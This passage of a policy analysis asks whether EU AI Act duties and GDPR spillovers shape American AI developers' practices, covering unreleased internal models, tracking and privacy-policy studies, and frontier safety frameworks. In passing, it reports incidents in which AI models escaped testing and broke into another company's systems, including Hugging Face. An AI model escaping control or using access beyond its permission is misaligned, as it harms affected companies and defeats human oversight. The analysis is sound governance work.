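Article 101 backs these requests with fines. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, giving false information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so American sales can raise it even when the breach concerns only Europe.

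The remedies are more limited geographically. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot stop the developer from selling it to Americans or training its successor. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says that a provider can also answer a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. A demand to reduce a risk could have more effect in America, because the developer might meet it by retraining a model that it sells everywhere, and American users would then get the change too.

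### Four models

Most of the duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity". A free chatbot counts, because the developer need not charge for it.

| Model | Do the duties on general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|
| Sold in the EU | Yes |
| Sold only in the US | No, unless it is a version of a model also sold in the EU or reaches the EU inside another company's product |
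| Used only inside the company | Disputed |
| Still in testing | Probably not at that stage, but the developer may have to account for its testing if it later sells the model in the EU |

If a model is **sold in the EU**, all the duties above apply, wherever the developer trained it. Some concern work done before release. The Commission told Soares that developers must manage a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which uses most of the computing power.

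A developer that sells its model only in the US supplies nothing on the EU market, so it has none of the duties in Articles 52 to 55. But if another American company builds the model into an app and sells the app in Europe, then under the guidelines the model counts as being on the European market and its developer as the provider, unless the developer had clearly excluded European use. If it had, the company that made the app becomes the provider. A developer can therefore avoid the duties by clearly excluding European use in its contracts.

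Another rule covers companies outside the EU if Europeans use the output of their AI system. It was meant partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results, but Slaughter and May (2026) think it could apply much more broadly. Because the rule concerns AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, a company it covers could have to follow the rules on high-risk uses but not Article 55.

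The guidelines also make it harder to sell different versions in different markets, because they treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. A developer that sells a cautious version in Germany and a less restricted one in Texas would have two versions of one model, and the Code requires it to describe the differences in their safeguards to the AI Office. The developer would not have to sell the cautious version in Texas, but it would find it hard to leave the Texan version out of its documentation.

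### Models used only inside the company

Internal models are a harder case because the Act treats systems and models differently. The Act covers a system when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" is defined to include a developer's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, so on a plain reading the Act does not cover a model that a company never releases.

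Recital 97 complicates that reading. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces its text, which contains four statements that do not fit together easily:

1. If a developer builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
2. The duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
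3. Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.
4. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the online journal Lawfare in September 2026, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. She starts with an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own technical report, a research model available only inside the company played the broadest confirmed part. Andrš considers whether the Act covers such models especially important for self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, because that work often happens inside the developer.

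Pistillo (2025) works through the legal argument in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation. The most persuasive version starts from the fact that a company's engineers can do little with a bare model until they connect it to tools, data and computers, which turns it into an AI system. When the developer lets its staff use the system, it puts the system into service. Under the first statement in Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, and the duties apply.

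Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the law could oddly cover a weak internal system but leave out the strongest models. The objection seems reasonable, but laws can have odd gaps. The argument also relies heavily on a recital, which, as Pistillo acknowledges when discussing another provision, cannot override the articles of the law it explains. Article 2 could easily have mentioned putting models into service.

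The words "in the Union" are a more practical weakness. Pistillo's reading covers American developers whose staff in Europe use the internal system or its output. A developer could respond by restricting the system to its American offices. Few companies would find that expensive, and it would certainly cost less than training a second model. Even if the Commission accepted the whole argument, the Act might therefore catch careless developers more often than those determined to avoid it.

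The second and third statements in the recital support opposite conclusions. If "always" overrides the exception for internal processes, the Act covers every internal model with systemic risk that a developer uses in the EU. But the same sentence refers to "relevant" obligations, and a developer could answer that no obligation is relevant until the model reaches the market. The guidelines slightly support Pistillo's position, because their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes". But that example has to be consistent with the recital, so it probably means processes that matter to customers or affect people's rights. An internal model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might well qualify as essential to a product, but the case would be weaker for a model that only runs experiments.

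Developers could also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, arguing that the word "sole" rules out a model that a company uses for research now and sells later. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the resulting system is in service.

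The Act does not define scientific research or product research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes them by scale and purpose. Scientific research on a chemical takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne a year, while research aimed at products can be done at factory scale. In AI, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would count as scientific research, and developing a model that makes training runs more efficient would count as product research.

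Pistillo concedes that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project with no planned product, and the EU's privacy law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. Discoveries from pure research also end up in later models. Still, a frontier model that helps a company build its next commercial model is hard to describe as serving science alone, so Article 2(6) looks like a poor defence for the internal models that cause most concern.

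### Models still in testing

Article 2(8) is a stronger defence. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo, who favours a broad reading on internal use, accepts that this work arguably falls outside the Act. The boundary is still unclear, because a company may use a model every day while continuing to test it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

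The escapes of summer 2026, which led to the AI Office's first inquiries, put this exclusion in dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

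Scannell has the stronger argument on the text. The definition of placing on the market requires someone to supply the model commercially, and no one has supplied an unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers. Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not describe an accident. Zhang Ying similarly concludes in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market, read together, leave a gap around unreleased models.

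Other specialists are less certain. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission has the powers it needs. But the powers he listed included restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which is the condition in dispute. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel found no clear consensus on models in testing and traced the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation.

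When the escaped model shares a pre-training run with one already on sale, the Commission can make a safer argument, that the developer failed to manage the risks of a model that the law plainly covers. Developers that signed the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also committed to assessing risks during development. Neither the argument nor the commitment helps much with a new model that the developer never sells in Europe.

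### Holding back the strongest models

A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to release will often keep using it internally. Pistillo notes that researchers commonly believe companies' most capable models are often the internal ones. If the narrow reading of the Act is right, European oversight is weakest for these models.

The AI Act is also weakest on unreleased models, where the repeal of Biden's order left the largest gap. That order's reporting duties applied whether or not a company meant to release the model. Article 52 might bring the Commission some early notifications, but a developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe can argue that it need not send one. California's 2025 law goes further by explicitly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

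Restricted releases are easier to classify. If a developer gives a model to a few partners and one of them is in the EU, the developer has probably placed the model on the EU market, even if the partner pays nothing. If all the partners are American, it probably hasn't. A developer could therefore release a powerful model only to American partners at first and keep it out of European oversight for months.

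The persistence claim is therefore strongest for models that developers sell widely. The argument that the Act covers a model used only in a Californian office is debatable, and a company with good lawyers would contest it for years.

### Other foreign rules, and the few copies of the AI Act

European liability law may cover some of what the Act misses. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective software. Gori pointed out to Soares that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that it lost control of a product against its will. He questioned whether an AI developer should be able to rely on that defense alone, or whether regulators should also ask what it did to prevent the escape. Liability applies after harm has occurred and does not provide regulators with routine reports.

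Outside the EU, South Korea has the most developed national law that binds the same companies. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review with the Ministry of Science and ICT but need no outside audit, according to Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Washington think tank CEPA. Officials can demand fixes after a system is on sale. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. At its half-year rate of sales, Anthropic takes in that much in less than half a minute. The fine will not influence these companies, but the law still might if they want good relations with Korean officials and customers.

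EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) also lists Vietnam's law and proposals in Canada and Brazil among those that treat AI as a product and regulate its safety. Canada's 2022 bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024, but Bologa reports that industry had already weakened some of its rules on high-risk systems.

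Elsewhere, there is little evidence of the de jure Brussels effect. Bologa found that Peru has two AI laws that echo the European one, though analysts doubt that Peru can enforce them. Norway, a close partner of the EU, is adopting the Act itself. Switzerland has chosen targeted changes to existing laws, Britain prefers guidance for each sector, and Japan relies mainly on voluntary frameworks. Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have also taken lighter approaches.

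Bologa cites other scholars who offer several reasons. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin blames the complexity of a law that combines product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the EU moved ahead of international efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process. Bologa adds the cost of the documents and audits required before a product can go on sale.

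These reasons mostly concern the rules for high-risk systems, which other countries have also tended to borrow. A government could copy those rules without imposing anything like Article 55 on a frontier developer. So if the EU relaxed its duties on general-purpose models, few laws elsewhere would be left to support the persistence claim. Bologa thinks a single widely publicized failure could still make the AI Act attractive to politicians who need a law quickly.

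## Statistical studies: did European privacy law change practice in America?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, lets people obtain or erase the data a company holds about them, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

The United States had no comparable federal law, and the GDPR generally does not apply when both the company and the user are outside the EU. If American companies gave Americans European protections anyway, the cause might be the de facto Brussels effect. Researchers have looked for this effect in website code, privacy policies and companies' answers to customers.

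### Tracking on websites outside the law's reach

Most websites load material such as advertisements, videos and tools for counting visitors from other companies' servers. Each request can give those companies information about the visitor. Some servers also set a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each one contacted. They grouped the sites by where their owners and audiences were located. For each group, they estimated the sudden change in this count when the GDPR took effect, allowing for the trends before and after.

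| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row, which covers about 62% of the sample, is the evidence for a Brussels effect. These sites had no legal duty to change, yet their response was about 30% as large as that of European sites with European audiences. Their 2.2% drop was still small. The average site in this group contacted about 15 outside domains, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer domain for every three sites.

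It also faded quickly. By mid-November 2018, sites in the last row were contacting far more outside domains than just before the GDPR. Their cookie use had also returned to its earlier level before dropping again in October. The October drop appeared in all four groups, around the time Apple's Safari and then Firefox began blocking tracking cookies, so the GDPR may have had little to do with it.

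Peukert and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear control group, because the GDPR could have influenced websites anywhere. They would therefore have attributed to the law any worldwide drop in tracking that something else caused in late May 2018. They checked one other possible cause, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which broke in March. Requests to Facebook's servers fell much more sharply after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal.

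The researchers may also have sorted some websites wrongly. They inferred a site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, so an American site with a few European readers could end up in the last row even though its lawyers were worried about the GDPR. This would make the spillover look larger than it was. Changes that sites made before May 2018 would make it look smaller, because they would seem to be part of the earlier trend.

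*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) uses a different method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group the law does not cover from the change in a group it does. Its main estimate is that the GDPR reduced the number of trackers by about 3.9. The estimate was 2.9 when the researchers compared Europeans visiting European sites with Americans visiting sites outside the EU. Because the two figures were similar, the researchers concluded that spillovers were limited.

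Difference-in-differences is better for measuring the GDPR's effect in Europe than its effect in America. It uses Americans as the baseline, so it can miss a real spillover. If the GDPR had removed one tracker from every page in the world, for example, the subtraction would have cancelled out the change. Peukert and colleagues' method, by contrast, can mistake an unrelated worldwide change for a spillover.

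### The rights that companies promised Americans

Privacy policies seem at first to show a much larger effect. In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found that 75% of firms in their sample used the same policy for American and European users. They studied 177 firms in various markets, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, and measured the GDPR's spillover by comparing how well the American and European policies complied with it.

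Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, was more sceptical. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites between November 2017 and October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were popular in the United States and run from outside the EU, and the rest were British and German sites for comparison. The American policies grew by 17% between April and July 2018, while the European ones grew by 60%.

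But longer policies did not necessarily give Americans more rights. Pinterest's American policy listed rights to obtain, correct and delete data, but only for users in Europe. Frankenreiter therefore checked 150 of the American sites by hand against nine GDPR requirements, seven on users' rights and two on the legal basis for collecting data.

| American sites in October 2018 | For European users | For American users |
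|---|---|---|
| Average number of requirements met, out of nine | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Sites meeting more than half of them | 52 of 150 | 10 of 150 |

Of the sites that met most of the requirements for Europeans, only about one in five did so for Americans. Protection for Americans did improve somewhat after April, with 44 sites strengthening it and 10 weakening it.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Frankenreiter's sample, 58 of the 150 sites treated Europeans better, so 61% treated both groups alike, which is not far from the other study's 75%. But many of those sites promised few rights to anyone, and a company can give different users different rights within a single policy, as Pinterest does. The share of companies with one policy is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans received European protections.

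Companies made different choices. Google and Facebook revised their policies worldwide, while Amazon and Facebook-owned WhatsApp revised only their European ones. Facebook's global promise also had exceptions. The company turned on facial recognition automatically for many Americans, but Europeans had to turn it on themselves.

Airbnb provides the nearest thing to a direct test of whether European privacy rights last once a company voluntarily extends them to Americans. In April 2018, its American policy told users that they could ask the company to erase their data, a right under European law. By January 2019, they could do so only "in certain jurisdictions".

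### Why some companies extended the rights

The two studies also disagree about companies' motives. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that companies were more likely to extend terms that were cheap to comply with, which is consistent with wanting to avoid the cost of running two standards. A physical presence in the EU was the best predictor of a spillover. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously.

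Some of the apparent spillover may simply be ordinary legal compliance. The GDPR covers data that a company handles in connection with the activities of an EU office, even if the user lives elsewhere. Frankenreiter notes that the limits of this rule were unclear because few courts had interpreted it. A cautious company with an office in Dublin might therefore have extended protections to Americans in case the law required it.

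Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for at least one group of users. He found that larger sites were more likely to treat all users alike. For a typical site, the predicted chance of a uniform policy rose from about 24% with 22 million monthly visits to about 40% with 113 million. The share of European visitors made no clear difference. The cost explanation implies that small sites should be the most likely to have uniform policies, because if a second set of practices carries a large fixed cost, large sites can more easily afford it.

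Seventy sites is a small sample, but the result suggests that some companies had other reasons. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend the rights, presumably because their customers care about privacy. Frankenreiter also suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to convince American regulators that new laws were unnecessary. This motive would weaken the persistence claim, because companies have less reason to appease Washington once it stops threatening to regulate.

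### From written promises to actual practice

Privacy policies are public and easy to compare, but a company may not do what its policy says. For *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (2021), Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues therefore recruited people in Canada and the EU to ask 35 multinational airlines and social media companies for their personal data. They compared the responses with those in similar studies from 2013. Compliance had improved for Canadians as well as Europeans, although Canada's federal privacy law had not changed.

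The paper attributes this mainly to the GDPR's tougher enforcement. The explanation is plausible because the previous European privacy law had very similar requirements but weaker enforcement powers. But the studies were five years apart, so companies may have improved for other reasons, such as better software. Canadians also already had a right of access under their own law. The European rule may therefore have helped companies obey a domestic duty they had neglected, whereas the persistence claim concerns a country that has withdrawn the duty altogether.

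The findings on tracking and privacy policies differ partly because the studies measured different things. A website owner who removes an advertising tool from shared code removes it for everyone, but can limit a right to Europeans by adding one sentence to the privacy policy. Shared code can still treat visitors differently depending on their location, however. According to *Beyond the Front Page* (2020), Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues loaded the same websites from different countries and found that around half set a cookie for visitors from outside the EU but not for Europeans.

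Later studies have to account for California's privacy law, which took effect in January 2020 and gives residents rights to obtain and delete their data. The data used by Peukert and colleagues and by Frankenreiter end before then, although companies may have begun preparing for the law in 2019. An American privacy policy from 2020 or later that offers erasure may reflect California's law rather than Europe's. A stated legal basis for processing data is a clearer sign of European influence, because California does not require one.

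More recent work still finds large differences between countries. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) cites evidence that American sites track visitors significantly more than European ones. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a comparison of ten jurisdictions. In Germany, users who ignored a cookie banner had 48.5% fewer tracker connections than users who accepted it, compared with 21.1% fewer in California. Brazil, India and South Korea have consent rules similar to Europe's, but their tracking levels were closer to places with looser laws. The researchers classed only Germany and Spain as having strong enforcement.

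Such comparisons show that the GDPR has not made practice uniform, but they cannot isolate the effect of enforcement, because Germany differs from Brazil in many other ways. *RegTrack* (2026) uses a more careful design that varies the browser, the user's location, the country hosting the site and the user's consent in one experiment. This design can separate how a site treats Americans from the effect of where its servers are, but it cannot show what American sites would have done without the GDPR.

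Web traffic provides less direct evidence. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) reports that users outside the EU made about 10% fewer visits to European sites after the GDPR and about 11% more to other sites. If all sites had applied the law to everyone, these users should have had no new reason to prefer one group of sites over the other. But visits can change for many other reasons, and visit counts don't measure how companies handled users' data.

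Switzerland offers another indirect test, because it aligned its privacy law with the GDPR in September 2023. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) compared tens of thousands of website policies shortly before and after the change and found that compliance rose. Five years of European influence had evidently not produced full compliance without a domestic law, even in a small country surrounded by EU members.

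### From websites to frontier models

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that AI regulation would probably have less reach outside Europe than the GDPR. In their view, a single standard is attractive to companies that handle data because most of their compliance costs are fixed and they would have to separate European practices from others early. They also pointed out that the GDPR applies much more widely outside Europe than a law about products on the European market.

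Their point about legal reach is persuasive, but Frankenreiter's results undermine the point about cost, at least for users' rights, because many companies easily gave these rights to Europeans without giving them to Americans. A second frontier model would be far more expensive than a second privacy policy, so on cost, evidence from the GDPR is more likely to understate than overstate the reach of some AI rules.

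The main differences push in both directions:

| How frontier AI differs from the websites | Likely effect on how far European rules reach into America |
|---|---|
| A second model may need a second training run | Stronger for limits on training; little change for filters and notices |
| One safety test can cover every customer of a shared model | Stronger for testing and risk assessment |
| Testing a model does not require a company to give up income from Americans' data | Stronger |
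| A few developers with European customers dominate, whereas many websites have few European users | Stronger |
| The AI Act covers models on the European market, without the GDPR's wider reach through European offices and data | Weaker |
| A developer can release a new model in America first or keep it out of Europe | Weaker |

The GDPR evidence therefore applies best to the parts of AI regulation that most resemble privacy rights, such as notices and user settings. Frankenreiter's figure of one in five is probably much too low for testing and securing a shared model, and it could be too high for models that never reach the European market.

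Averages are also less useful when there are few developers. An estimate based on hundreds of websites cannot predict whether OpenAI will behave like Google, which changed its policy worldwide, or like Amazon. If one large developer treats European and American users differently, that could affect a large share of American users at once.

Regulating a small number of large companies does not guarantee a strong spillover either. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online content, places its main duties on platforms with more than 45 million European users. Siegmann and Anderljung expected much of it to have only a weak de facto effect, because platforms could treat European users differently at little cost. They made this forecast shortly before the law was adopted, but their reasoning fits what happened with privacy rights.

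The studies all examine a European rule arriving in a country that had no equivalent, rather than a country repealing one. This limitation matters especially for the persistence claim. In 2018, American companies could leave their practices for Americans unchanged, so the GDPR results may understate persistence where American and European duties have overlapped for years. Biden's order and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had no such overlap.

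The American privacy record is discouraging for the rebuilding claim. After the GDPR took effect, the chief executives of Alphabet and Apple and a senior Microsoft executive called for similar American rules, though Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell whether the companies lobbied for them in practice. By 2024, companies had had systems for complying with the European law for six years, but Congress had not passed a similar federal law. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law that numerous federal privacy bills had failed to advance. Davis thought the spillover might make a federal law easier to pass by giving legislators something to build on, but might also weaken the case for reform.

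## What frontier developers publish, and what they release in Europe

Frontier developers are few enough to examine individually. Their published documents show which safety work they promise for all customers and which they do only for Europe. Their release dates show how often they have withheld models from Europeans.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

In August 2025, Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported the first list of signatories. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was slightly shorter, with 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, but the frontier developers had not changed their positions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed all three chapters, as had Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had signed none.

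Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company changed its behaviour. Anthropic said it would sign because the Code advanced principles it had long championed, which suggests that it expected to change little. Google signed despite its concern that slower approvals and exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For the persistence claim, its partial signature is worth almost as much as a full one, because the chapter it accepted is the one on severe risks.

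Meta objected to the Code as a whole. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, warned that the rules would hinder the development of advanced models in Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. A Commission spokesperson replied that companies that complied by other means risked closer scrutiny.

Meta has also resisted oversight in the United States. In June 2026, it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews of its models, according to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). However, MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) reports that Meta did sign a separate European code in July, on labelling AI-generated content.

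Meta's latest model, Muse Wonder, is an example of how little freedom a company gains by staying outside the Code. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's duties in Europe depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, but this probably overstates how much publishing them matters. The Act's exemption for open models does not extend to those with systemic risk, and a model that matches ChatGPT and Claude, as Meta says this one does, has very likely passed the 10^25 threshold.

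### OpenAI's framework for California and Europe

OpenAI has had a voluntary policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, since 2023. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, about its legal obligations, but said the older policy was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is both the framework that California's 2025 law requires and the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI must have under the European Code.

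The framework covers any model that meets California's definition of a frontier model or the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, wherever its users live. The European definition is much wider. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, California's threshold, and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. A developer has no duties in California for a model in the second group, but must meet the full set of European duties if it sells the model in Europe.

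OpenAI's definition of danger combines elements of the two laws. It uses the Code's four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its only figures for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, are those in California's law.

For three of the four risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. In cyber offence, a first-tier model gives about as much help as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack. A second-tier model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A third-tier model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before release, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier. It commits not to deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high.

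OpenAI sets no such tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. CSIS found that none of the American state bills it examined covers this risk, so OpenAI's plan is least developed for a risk that only European law covers. This may be partly because the subject is new. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, even though California's law covers that risk.

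The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but it covers internal models only for the risk that they get around human oversight. This wording reflects California's law, which expressly covers internal use, more than the AI Act, whose application to internal models is disputed. The framework does not seem to cover a researcher's misuse of an unreleased model to design a weapon, although its security measures do protect the weights of unreleased models.

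A few parts of OpenAI's compliance work exist only for Europe. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*.

| Practice | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers and tests before release | All covered models |
| Report on each model's risks | All covered models; one document meets both laws |
| Decision every six months on whether to update that report | Most capable models subject to the AI Act |
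| Plan to correct any failure to follow the Code | EU only |
| Risk oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | EU only |
| Summaries of training data | Required by the EU, but anyone can read them |
| Channel for copyright complaints under the Code | EU only |

The shared part includes the expensive work of testing and safeguarding a model. The Europe-only items are mostly procedures that OpenAI could withhold from Americans at little cost, as the economic theory predicts. The six-monthly decision is the most valuable of them, because a model can become more dangerous after release as OpenAI trains it further or connects it to new tools. But OpenAI does not have to update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

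The combined document is modest evidence for the persistence claim. If California repealed its law, OpenAI could delete the references to it, but the Code would still require a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI would have little reason to write a weaker version for Americans who use the same model.

OpenAI's public commitments are not always as firm as the Code's. The company writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires independent evaluation unless an exception applies. The full framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may be stricter than the public summary, but for now Americans can hold the company only to the weaker public wording.

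### What the other developers publish

Anthropic also separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

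This separation helps show what might survive without any law. Anthropic can change the voluntary policy whenever it likes, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several revisions. It can revise the compliance framework only within legal limits. Anthropic made this argument for California's law, writing that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. The same reasoning applies to the European Code.

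Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, explains that the framework centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The current edition of the *Frontier Safety Framework* also calls for the company to identify a risk, reduce it, assess what remains and decide whether that is acceptable, which is much the same sequence as the Code requires.

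Microsoft published the first version of its framework, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), five months before the Code. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) repeats long passages from it almost word for word, including the principle that requirements apply to highly capable models and not to weaker ones. Microsoft cannot have been complying with the Code when it wrote the first version, but it may have had the AI Act in mind, since the Act was already law.

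xAI's timing is more suggestive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of company policies with the Code's measures by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025. That was less than three weeks after the European duties began and shortly after xAI had signed the safety chapter. California's law had not yet passed. Still, a date cannot reveal a motive, and xAI's competitors had published frameworks long before.

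Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tie their main commitments to a model or its capabilities, not to the customer's country. Many privacy policies from 2018, by contrast, gave some rights only to Europeans.

The frameworks are better evidence of companies' promises than of their conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it described the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. SaferAI, which also rates these companies, gave the best of them only 34% for risk-management maturity, according to CSIS. European rules could preserve these frameworks for years without making them demanding.

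### Did European rules cause these practices?

Much of what the Code requires was already common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an AI evaluation group, traces the first voluntary safety policies to September 2023, almost two years before the Code. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety policy. Five of them (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia) are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so a company can publish one without signing the Code.

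According to CSIS, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the Code's safety and security measures with several companies' public frameworks in 2025 and found a great deal of alignment. One would expect this if the Code's drafters had started from what companies were already doing. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI says it had already been testing models before release, publishing reports on them and bringing in outside testers for years before the Code.

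CSIS goes further and argues that American and European rules evolved together. It compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS gives three reasons to doubt that a Brussels effect produced this overlap.

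The first is timing. CSIS considers Biden's order of October 2023 the earliest influential document on governing frontier AI, and the order's computing threshold became a reference point for both the state bills and the negotiators of the AI Act. The second is that some of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards began chairing the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and also co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. The third is that the same few companies advised legislators in each jurisdiction.

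The chronology is the strongest of these points. The shared personnel could as easily have brought European ideas to California as American ideas to Brussels, and CSIS accepts that EU policy may have had some influence. The CSIS argument is a good reason not to credit Europe with inventing the safety framework.

However, the persistence claim could hold even if European law introduced no new practices, because a law that copies what companies already do can still stop them from abandoning it later. Showing that effect would require a case in which a company wanted to drop a practice but kept it because of European law. None of these documents describes such a case, and a company would have little reason to publicise one.

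A more practical test is to look for practices that European law requires and American law does not. Addressing harmful manipulation is the clearest example. Google added a critical capability level for it in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code (Google DeepMind, 2025). When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, its summary listed cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the summary, but the thresholds in its voluntary policy still did not cover it.

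Anthropic's case is more persuasive because the risk appears in the document it wrote for regulators and not among the thresholds it chose for itself. Google attributed its change to work with outside experts and lessons from earlier versions, and it might have added the new level without the Code. Together with OpenAI's exploratory section, these changes suggest that the Code has widened the range of risks developers consider. They do not show that anyone has withheld or changed a model because of manipulation.

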